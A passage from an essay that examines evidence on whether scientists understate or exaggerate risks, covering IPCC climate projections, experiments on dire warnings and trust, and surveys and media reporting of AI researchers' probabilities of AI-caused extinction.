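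Brysse and colleagues also looked at how the 2007 report handled the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. Parts of West Antarctica were changing faster than the available models could explain. The report could have given rough estimates of how much faster the ice might flow into the sea, or presented its total as a lower bound. It instead assumed that the flow would stay about the same, which treated a danger nobody could calculate as close to zero, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Several scientists soon published higher estimates, some as high as two metres. The report's authors defended their choice as the best judgement possible at the time, and Brysse and colleagues accept that it may have been.

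The same IPCC assessment contained an overly alarming date for the glaciers and a possibly too reassuring figure for sea level, written by separate working groups. The evidence for least drama comes mainly from the group that covers physical science, which can test its projections against thermometers and tide gauges. The glacier error came from the group that covers effects on people and nature. A critic who cites the glacier date and a defender who cites the sea-level figure may both be right about the part they have read.

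Brysse and colleagues give two explanations for the caution. Scientists value restraint, so they demand stronger evidence for dramatic results than for unremarkable ones. They also fear being accused of crying wolf. In February 1992, NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared that year, though one did form in 2011. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said there would be no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

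The evidence for least drama has weaknesses. Brysse and colleagues relied on a few earlier reviews, which shared some of their data and, as they acknowledge, covered only a fraction of all climate projections. One review, by Pielke, found that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. Many of the comparisons span less than twenty years, so natural variation could explain some of the gaps between projections and observations. Brysse and colleagues also cited emissions, which were then tracking the highest scenarios, as a sign of underestimation, though they noted that this might mean little over so short a period. Emissions growth slowed soon afterwards, so the example now counts against least drama.

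A cautious assessment also doesn't show that scientists are cautious everywhere. Brysse and colleagues studied peer-reviewed work and official reports, which other scientists review before publication, whereas Schneider was concerned with what to say on television. A scientist might help write a restrained chapter on sea level and then describe RCP8.5 as the future in an interview.

Their interviews do contain something close to an admission of understatement, which critics of climate alarm rarely mention. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that for many scenarios scientists' best guesses had been worse than the figures in the IPCC's report. He explained this by the "crying wolf principle", that people stop believing anyone who raises the alarm too often. If he was right, some scientists protected their credibility by stating less danger than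 they believed in, which misleads the public just as much as strategic exaggeration does.

Understatement also does more harm when the audience expects exaggeration. Suppose a scientist expects the sea to rise by 100 centimetres but reports 80 to avoid raising a false alarm. A town council that assumes scientists exaggerate by a quarter divides that by 1.25 and builds its sea wall for a rise of 64. Both have lowered the estimate for fear of a false alarm, so the wall is 36 centimetres too low.

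## Experiments on dire and uncertain warnings

Shanklin's "crying wolf principle" and Schneider's belief that caveats lose an audience are guesses about how people react to warnings. Researchers can test such guesses by assigning people at random to read different messages and asking them the same questions afterward. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so the message is the likely cause of any difference in their answers that is too large to be explained by chance.

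A warning can affect people's belief in the danger, their trust in the speaker, and their actions, and any of these can change without the others. Someone might finish a frightening article more worried about floods but less trusting of scientists and no more willing to pay a carbon tax.

A dire message may also be accurate, which makes it different from one that people later learn was exaggerated. Participants in a typical experiment read the message once, answer questions a few minutes later and go home. The reputation model predicts that a speaker loses credibility after a listener notices a false alarm, and most experiments end before then.

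### Apocalyptic endings

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that frightening messages about the climate might make some people doubt the science, because dire predictions threaten a common belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. A person can protect that belief by deciding that the disaster isn't coming.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes a first experiment with 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley. The students answered questions about their politics, their scepticism about global warming and how just they thought the world was. They then read a news article about global warming, which ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions, for the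 other half.

Students who believe in a just world may differ from others in many ways, so in a second experiment Feinberg and Willer tried to induce the belief. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they asked 45 people in 15 American cities to unscramble sentences. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest on sentences with the opposite meaning. They all then answered questions about their scepticism.

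People who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about climate change after a dire message without a solution, and less sceptical after a dire message with one. People with a weak belief did not show this pattern. Feinberg and Willer concluded that greater scepticism made people less willing to act against climate change.

Willer later described both messages as dire and said they differed in whether the problem looked solvable. If so, an advocate could describe an equally severe danger without putting people off, as long as she also said what could be done about it. The experiments are often taken as evidence against alarming the public, but they did not test whether a bigger stated danger persuades people less than a smaller one.

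They were also very small. Dividing the 97 students by article and then into stronger and weaker believers in a just world leaves about 24 people in each group. By a rough calculation, a comparison between two groups of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average member of one group above about 79% of the other. Real effects are usually much smaller. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 76 persuasion experiments with an average effect of 0.08.

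Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In 2021 they and two colleagues wrote that the original studies were underpowered (too small to detect realistic effects reliably) and that public opinion had shifted since. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) proposed several replications with 6,860 participants in total, about 48 times the 142 in the two original experiments combined. The 2011 result is a reasonable hypothesis, but the original experiments were too small to establish it.

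### Gloom in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger trial, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, all proposed by experts. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, intended to produce negative emotions. Others included a letter to a child who would read it in the future and a text that made climate change feel closer to home. A control group read a passage from a literary work.

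All participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They also said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task to have real trees planted. The task was to search through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page finished, up to eight.

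The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other approach. The information people offered to share was practical rather than gloomy, and described how much a person could cut food-related emissions by eating less meat and dairy. However, saying that one would share something takes no effort.

Belief and policy support changed much less. No approach raised average belief by more than 2.3 points or average policy support by more than 2.6. The gloomy message appeared to reduce support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. The researchers had not asked about belief beforehand and estimated it with a statistical model, so this finding is less certain than the averages. These people are a minority, since average belief was almost 86, but campaigners who need a few more votes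 for a law may need their support.

The gloomy message also reduced the number of trees that people planted. Of the trial's results, this one comes closest to supporting the fear that warnings leave people fatalistic. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider the possibility that participants felt planting a few trees was futile against such an enormous problem.

Another possible explanation is that participants had run out of patience. The letter to a future child and an appeal to work together also reduced tree planting, even though the letter had increased policy support more than any other approach. The approaches that reduced planting took the longest to complete. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other approaches seemed to increase planting, though some of the negative effects remained. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the question is still open. A trial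 in which every group read a text of the same length would help separate the effects of fatigue and despair.

The trial did not measure trust in scientists, so it can't show whether the gloomy message made its source less credible.

### Sceptics who were expected to harden

Tohidi and colleagues tested a more general fear, that telling climate sceptics about climate change only makes them more sceptical. They sampled from 3.6 million news articles and asked people to rate them, then chose the 60 that raters expected to persuade sceptics most. They then asked 795 Americans to predict how each article would affect different kinds of reader. Climate advocates expected the articles to have almost no effect on sceptics, while sceptics expected them to make other sceptics more opposed to climate policy.

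The researchers then recruited 1,000 American sceptics and analysed the answers of 935. About two-thirds had read one of the 60 articles, while the control group had read about something unrelated, such as space exploration. Those who read about the climate became more concerned about it by 0.23 standard deviations, so the average reader of a climate article was more concerned than about 59% of the control group. Even the 35 articles that both advocates and sceptics had expected to backfire were persuasive.

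The sceptics got the direction of the effect wrong, predicting −0.52 standard deviations. The difference of 0.75 between their prediction and the real effect doesn't measure how far off they were, because the two figures are in different units. The researchers divided the predictions by how much the predictions varied, and the real effects by how much readers' attitudes varied.

The articles had no overall effect on support for climate policy, intentions to live in a more climate-friendly way, or how much of a bonus payment participants gave to campaign groups. Policy support did rise among weaker sceptics. The paper gives the increase as 1.3 standard deviations, but this is probably a misprint for 0.13, because the average of all four outcomes rose by only 0.11 in that group.

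The experiment is good evidence that sceptics do not automatically harden their views when they read about a danger. It is weaker evidence about apocalyptic warnings, because the articles were ordinary news stories with little emotional language. Strong sceptics felt slightly worse after reading even these articles, though the change could have been due to chance. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that strong negative emotions might have prevented people from changing their minds. If they are right, a more frightening article could have been less persuasive.

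Raters had picked the articles as persuasive, but the predictions were useless for telling which of the 60 would work best, so picking them that way may not have improved the result much.

### Best cases, worst cases and the unknowable

Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and their colleagues tested how stating doubts affects trust in scientists. They showed a prediction about sea level to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults (De Witte, 2019, *How uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*).

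Some participants read only the most likely outcome, such as a rise of about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Others also read a worst case, and a third group read both a best and a worst case, for example that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7 feet. The share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher among those who read both the best and worst cases than among those who read only the most likely outcome.

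Half of the participants also read that storm surges could make the effects of rising seas "worse in unpredictable ways" and that nobody could therefore measure the full damage in advance. This removed the benefit, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the most likely figure. The results were similar for Democrats and Republicans and at every level of education.

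The researchers concluded that people accept uncertainty when it has limits but distrust it otherwise. However, the sentence about storm surges also made the prediction more alarming by raising the possibility of worse damage but not of milder damage. Some readers may have reacted to the extra bad news rather than to the admission of ignorance. A version in which an unknown factor could make matters either better or worse would have separated the two effects.

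The result counts against the idea that caveats always reduce a scientist's credibility, but it doesn't refute Schneider, who worried about losing the audience altogether. Survey participants read whatever the researchers show them, so the experiment measures trust among people who are already paying attention. A scientist who gives a range might gain the trust of those who hear it but reach fewer people.

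Sea-level rise is also easier to give a range for than many other dangers. Hinton's caveat about his own p(doom), that nobody really knows how to estimate it, sets no limits comparable to "between 1 and 7 feet." The sea-level result may not apply to AI, but if it does, researchers could lose trust by admitting how little they know.

*Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a new American trial, reviews other experiments on admitting uncertainty and finds that it seems to increase trust on average, although some studies found the opposite. The studies used such different methods that the review could not explain why their results differed.

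### What people infer about the sender

People who hear that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate learn something about the scientists as well as the climate. Experts might agree because they are skilled and have all found the truth, or because they share a bias or are colluding. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested which conclusions people draw.

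In a nationally representative survey, 2,545 Americans imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99% of climate scientists agreed, and at each level rated their own belief in human-caused climate change. They also rated the scientists' skill at finding the truth and their bias, meaning a tendency to take a position whatever the evidence. One group of 847 got no other information.

In this group, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by an average of 0.24 points out of 100, the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points, and their perceived bias by 0.11. Going from 50% to 99% agreement would therefore add about 12 points to belief, 7 to perceived skill and 5 to perceived bias. People took greater agreement as a sign of both skill and bias, but on average the effect on perceived skill was larger.

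These judgements about scientists accounted for a little under half of the effect on belief in the main survey, and for 40% and 9% in two further experiments, so it is uncertain how much they mattered.

Orchinik and colleagues also report that 54% of participants lowered their belief when agreement rose from 97% to 99%. This is weak evidence that near-unanimity looks suspicious. At the average rate, two extra points of agreement should raise belief by only about half a point, and few people can place a slider that precisely. If participants had moved it slightly at random, about half of them would have lowered their belief. There is better evidence of backfire over the whole range from 50% to 99%, where an estimated 26% of participants tended to lower their belief as agreement increased.

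The experiment concerned agreement among scientists, not the size of a risk, but similar reasoning may apply to a frightening forecast. When a researcher says that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, listeners may conclude that the researcher knows something alarming, tends to make alarming claims, or both.

Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a short text meant to improve their view of climate scientists. A paragraph about the long history of climate science raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points out of 100, and the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed with it by about 2. Another paragraph, on how scientific institutions limit bias, seemed to raise perceived skill by almost 2 points but had little effect on perceived bias, which it was meant to reduce. An accusation of exaggerating is about bias, so a text like this may do little to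 answer it, even if it makes the scientist seem more competent.

Most attempts to increase trust have small effects or none. PsyPost's *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* quotes a researcher whose team tried several messages on American conservatives, none of which increased their trust in scientists. The most conservative participants already rated their trust in scientists at an average of 4.93 on a seven-point scale, against 5.75 for the most liberal, so there was less distrust to reduce than many people assume.

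The new trial will compare 20 such messages. *Research Design*, from the Strengthening Trust in Climate Scientists Megastudy, says that few researchers have tested ways to increase trust in climate scientists, although across 55 countries this trust was the strongest predictor of belief in climate change and support for climate policy. Belief may partly cause the trust, since people who already accept climate change have more reason to trust those who warn of it.

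The trial's *Questionnaire* measures trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and gives control groups something irrelevant to read, such as a history of neckties. One message points out that insurance companies rely on climate scientists' projections and lose money if those projections are wrong. This directly answers the suspicion behind the cheap-talk models, because an insurer has a strong reason to find out whether scientists exaggerate. In another message, a climate scientist explains that his field's models had underestimated summer warming in Europe and that further research improved them. The results may show whether people trust scientists more when they admit an error. The plan is dated 15 April 2026, and the team had apparently not published results by early October.

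### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of AI extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

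Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. A control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

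The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The results on distraction were mixed. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people slightly *more* likely to think AI could cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they reduced the impact that people expected from those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, a difference that large would appear about 5% of the time if the headlines had no effect, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate more statements, found no such reduction. Hoes and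 Gilardi conclude that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction, which is a more accurate summary than the article's title.

A person filling in a rating scale can also rate every danger highly, but a newspaper with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual readers but considers the question open for institutions, including in their funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

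Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trust in the people giving the warning, so their participants may have become more worried about AI while also thinking less of the researchers who warned them.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that had come to hear a much longer warning. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with his co-author on the study, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who also raised objections. The audience then asked questions.

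About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". This differs from an ordinary p(doom), which includes the chance that governments step in.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. Participants chose from ranges up to 20 points wide, and the researchers used the midpoint of each, so a few people near the middle moving up one range was enough to raise the median by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 participants, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

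Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard a little about the subject before, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. All the groups had started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that ten people are too few to show that experts find the argument unconvincing.

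Someone who has heard little about a subject should usually learn more from a talk than someone who has studied it, so one would expect this pattern if the arguments were good. One would also expect it if a confident speaker could sway people who didn't know the counterarguments, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

The study also had no control group. An hour is too short for much else to have changed people's minds, but some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, even though the surveys were anonymous. A control audience that heard an equally confident talk by a sceptic would have helped show how much of the change came from this particular argument. The attendees were also unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction, and half already put the risk at around 50% or higher. Another 40 people answered only the first survey.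 If those who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured average change is too large.

The share of respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether the audience trusted the speaker, or what anyone did about AI in the following weeks.

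### When an audience learns of an exaggeration

None of these experiments shows what happens when people find out that a warning was inflated. Feinberg and Willer's students never learned whether the apocalyptic article overstated the danger, and Howe's participants never saw whether the predictions of sea-level rise over the next century came true. Surveys taken after the IPCC's glacier error come closer, but they did not randomly assign some people to hear about the error and others not to. Researchers have done little work on how to increase trust in climate scientists, and how exaggeration reduces that trust is an even narrower question.

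A suitable experiment would need at least two stages. All participants would first read a scientist's warning, for example that a chemical has a 20% chance of causing a serious illness. One group would then learn that she had privately estimated 2%, another that she had made an honest mistake, and a third would learn nothing more. Finally, all three groups would read her warning about a different danger. If this warning persuaded the first group less than the third, the exaggeration would have reduced her credibility. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people punish dishonesty more than error. To test whether the exaggeration also reduces trust in other scientists, half of each group could read the second warning from a different scientist.

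Such a study need not be large if the reputation model is roughly right. In the earlier example, a false alarm reduced belief after the next warning from 43% to 24%. If people's answers typically varied by about 30 points, around 40 participants in each group would usually be enough to detect that 19-point difference. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take more than 500 in each group, still fewer people than Vlasceanu and colleagues recruited in Sweden alone.

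Researchers who invented the scientist would have to lie to participants, and some teams, such as Vlasceanu and colleagues in their trial, rule out deception. Researchers could use a real case instead. Half the participants might read only that Himalayan glaciers are shrinking, while the other half also read about the IPCC's withdrawn date for the glaciers' disappearance. Both groups would then read the same new IPCC projection, say for sea level, and report how much they believed it.

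## Published probabilities of AI catastrophe and the charge that they are inflated

Critics who accuse AI researchers of inflating their p(doom) rarely know a researcher's private estimate to compare with the public one. The public estimate is often unclear too, because the speaker, or whoever reported the figure, didn't specify the outcome or the time frame.

### What the best-known figures refer to

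Hinton's much-quoted 10–20% is for human extinction, while Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly". In his BBC interview in September 2026, Hinton accepted a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Some equally prominent researchers avoid numbers. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares calls the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned of permanently losing control of AI, according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

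| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | not given | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | not given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade | International Business Times |
| Elon Musk | not given | up to 20% | "the risk", listed after Hinton's figure for extinction | not given | Axios |
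| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | human extinction | the next decade | Axios |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "the very near term" | Chivers |
| Nate Soares | September 2026 | "the most likely outcome" | everyone dies | not given | Scripps News |

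One person could truthfully give several of these figures. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, an 8% chance that it takes permanent control but leaves people alive, and a 12% chance that it causes some other disaster, such as a world war. Her p(doom) is 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on what she counts as doom.

Some forecasts are also conditional. Axios quotes Christiano as expecting people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better ways of making it do what they intend. The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional. Someone who is 90% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but sees only a 30% chance that anyone builds it this century, has an overall p(doom) of 27% for the century.

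### How reporting merges them

The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combines two people's warnings. It says Anthropic researchers put the chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade" above 10%. In the article itself, Hubinger gives that figure for the next ten years, while Coxon speaks of the end of the decade and gives no figure. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the four years to 2030.

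Headlines can also name a different outcome from the one a source described. Chivers's headline says that AI pioneers reaffirmed a warning of human extinction, but the quote from Christiano that the article highlights is about losing control. Christiano thinks this could be deadly, but he wrote that "most people could die", which is not extinction.

Reports of "catastrophe" are especially likely to mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if things went on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe include a financial loss of $100 billion, which need not kill anyone. A headline could accurately say that experts see a better than one-in-ten chance of AI catastrophe within five years, and still mislead readers who assume that a catastrophe involves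 deaths.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, is an example of careful reporting. It gives the results of a large survey of AI researchers and warns that the figures include outcomes other than extinction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk, ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The respondents, who had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the group's survey a year earlier.

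The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this exaggerates the change, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Portfolio puts the 2024 share at 51%, counting the different versions of the question together.

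Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* accused the 2023 round of the survey of inflating the danger. People who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would raise the average even if everyone answered honestly. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. It also reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

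This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but weaker evidence of what researchers who never replied think. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people in 2024 and analysed 1,580 answers, about 8%. Its sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences from which it recruits.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), seems to contradict these results. It asked thousands of researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, a finding that Nature reported in April 2026. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%) and hype about AI (5.1%).

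AI Impacts gives this survey's response rate as 4%, and O'Donovan and colleagues give it as 7.6%. The higher figure counts everyone who started the survey, while the lower one counts only the 4,260 of 99,516 invited people whose answers the team analysed.

The team counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Someone who fears losing control of AI may well have extinction in mind, but the two categories together would come to at most 7%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that the team's survey "suggests not". That doesn't follow, because the question let each person name only one thing, and someone who named a different worry may still be concerned about extinction.

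The answers from AI Impacts' own respondents show how both results can be true. When they rated several dangers separately, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. A large minority was seriously concerned about such an AI, but most respondents would not have ranked it first.

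Still, it is strange for someone who believes there is a 10% chance of everyone dying to worry more about misinformation. Some researchers may expect the danger to be decades away, or may have been thinking mainly of permanent disempowerment. Others may say "10%" loosely, to mean that something is possible and serious. The UCL result is a reason not to take the 10% median literally, though it doesn't refute it.

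Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose slower and 34% chose faster. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted, although the samples and questions could explain some of the difference.

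### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) puts the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the median estimates from spring 2026 for such a catastrophe caused by AI:

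| By the end of | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The experts' figures are two to three times the superforecasters'. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is 5%, or 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030, so a journalist could quote either number from the same project.

FRI and AI Impacts ask about different events. If AI took permanent control of the world without killing anyone, only AI Impacts' question would cover it. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, and the survivors rebuilt, only FRI's question would cover it. FRI's question also has a deadline, unlike AI Impacts' general question.

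FRI's figures do set an upper limit on extinction, because a disaster that kills everyone also kills more than 10% of people. The median expert's probability of extinction by AI before 2050 is therefore at most 2%. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times that limit, for a period less than half as long. This makes him unusual among experts, but not necessarily insincere or wrong.

Earlier FRI projects found wider gaps. In a 2022 tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a gap of 20% to 0.12% in the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so that gap can't be used to compare experts with superforecasters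 in general.

Nobody can yet tell which group is closer to the truth. The experts know more about AI but are self-selected, and the superforecasters' track record is on short-term questions.

### Advocates who want action

The simplest accusation is that campaigners inflate the probability of AI catastrophe to get governments to act. The best argument for it concerns incentives. A bookmaker who sets bad odds loses money, but someone who overstates p(doom) can raise funds and win attention now, and only many decades without a catastrophe would expose the error. Sceptics also point out that advocates once argued that even a minute chance of extinction would justify enormous efforts, because so many future lives were at stake. Many people dismissed this as a kind of blackmail, and the sceptics suspect that advocates then raised their estimates to overcome the objection.

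AI improved greatly over the same years, so an honest forecaster could also have raised her estimate. By the threshold argument, campaigners who want only more safety research have less reason to inflate their estimates than those who want to halt the industry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was already pessimistic before the chatbot boom. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes a post from April 2022 in which he announced a strategy of "death with dignity" and said it was obvious that humanity would not solve the problem of controlling AI. He published it on April Fool's Day, ostensibly as a joke, but his 2025 book with Soares is just as bleak. Telling supporters that they have almost certainly lost is also an odd way to motivate them.

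### Companies with something to sell

In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, made the best-known version of the charge against companies. He compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, while bootleggers profited from it. In his view, the bootleggers of AI are executives who want rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

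The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* also argued that doomsday talk helps technology firms, but for nearly the opposite reason. It said that picturing AI as all-powerful encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. A company might gain either way, by welcoming licences that keep out start-ups while resisting liability for present harms. But the theory that firms promote doomsday talk for their own gain is hard to test if both more and less regulation count as proof of the motive. A better test would be which laws a company supported and who would have paid for them.

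Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused more hype or investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for this growth, since its success could have attracted both investors and people worried about extinction. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

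People who repeat the charge tend to overlook that the Baptists in Andreessen's comparison meant what they said. A company that profits from alarm can hire people who are already alarmed and let them talk, so no one has to lie. Even if Anthropic gained from Hubinger's warning, that would not show that he inflated his estimate.

### Numbers that may mean very little

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that p(doom) estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, whatever the motives behind them. Hinton partly conceded this in the caveat to his 10% estimate, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of such figures as a "gut feeling". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof.

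AI Impacts' survey supplies some of the best evidence for this objection. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would be as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about machines taking over every *occupation*, they gave 2098. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, so the two answers should be close, but they are 56 years apart. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, the difference between a p(doom) of 5% and one of 10% may not mean much.

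AI Impacts still defends collecting the guesses. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI feared extinction, and the survey showed this was false. It also argues that governments have to guess when they decide whether to regulate a technology, even if they never write the guess down. The first argument is stronger because it uses the figures only as evidence of what researchers think, and they can be good evidence of that even if they are poor evidence of the risk.

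Researchers can also honestly reach very different probabilities. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments from a popular interview podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow from it, and seldom about present facts or whether extinction would be bad. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, expects personal AI assistants to block attempts at manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail, and new defences to appear after each new threat. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, thinks permanent control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, with no second chance after a failure. LeCun's premises imply a low p(doom) and Yampolskiy's a very high one. The study covers only what people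 said in public, so it can't show whether they believed it.

### Marcus on how warnings sped up the race

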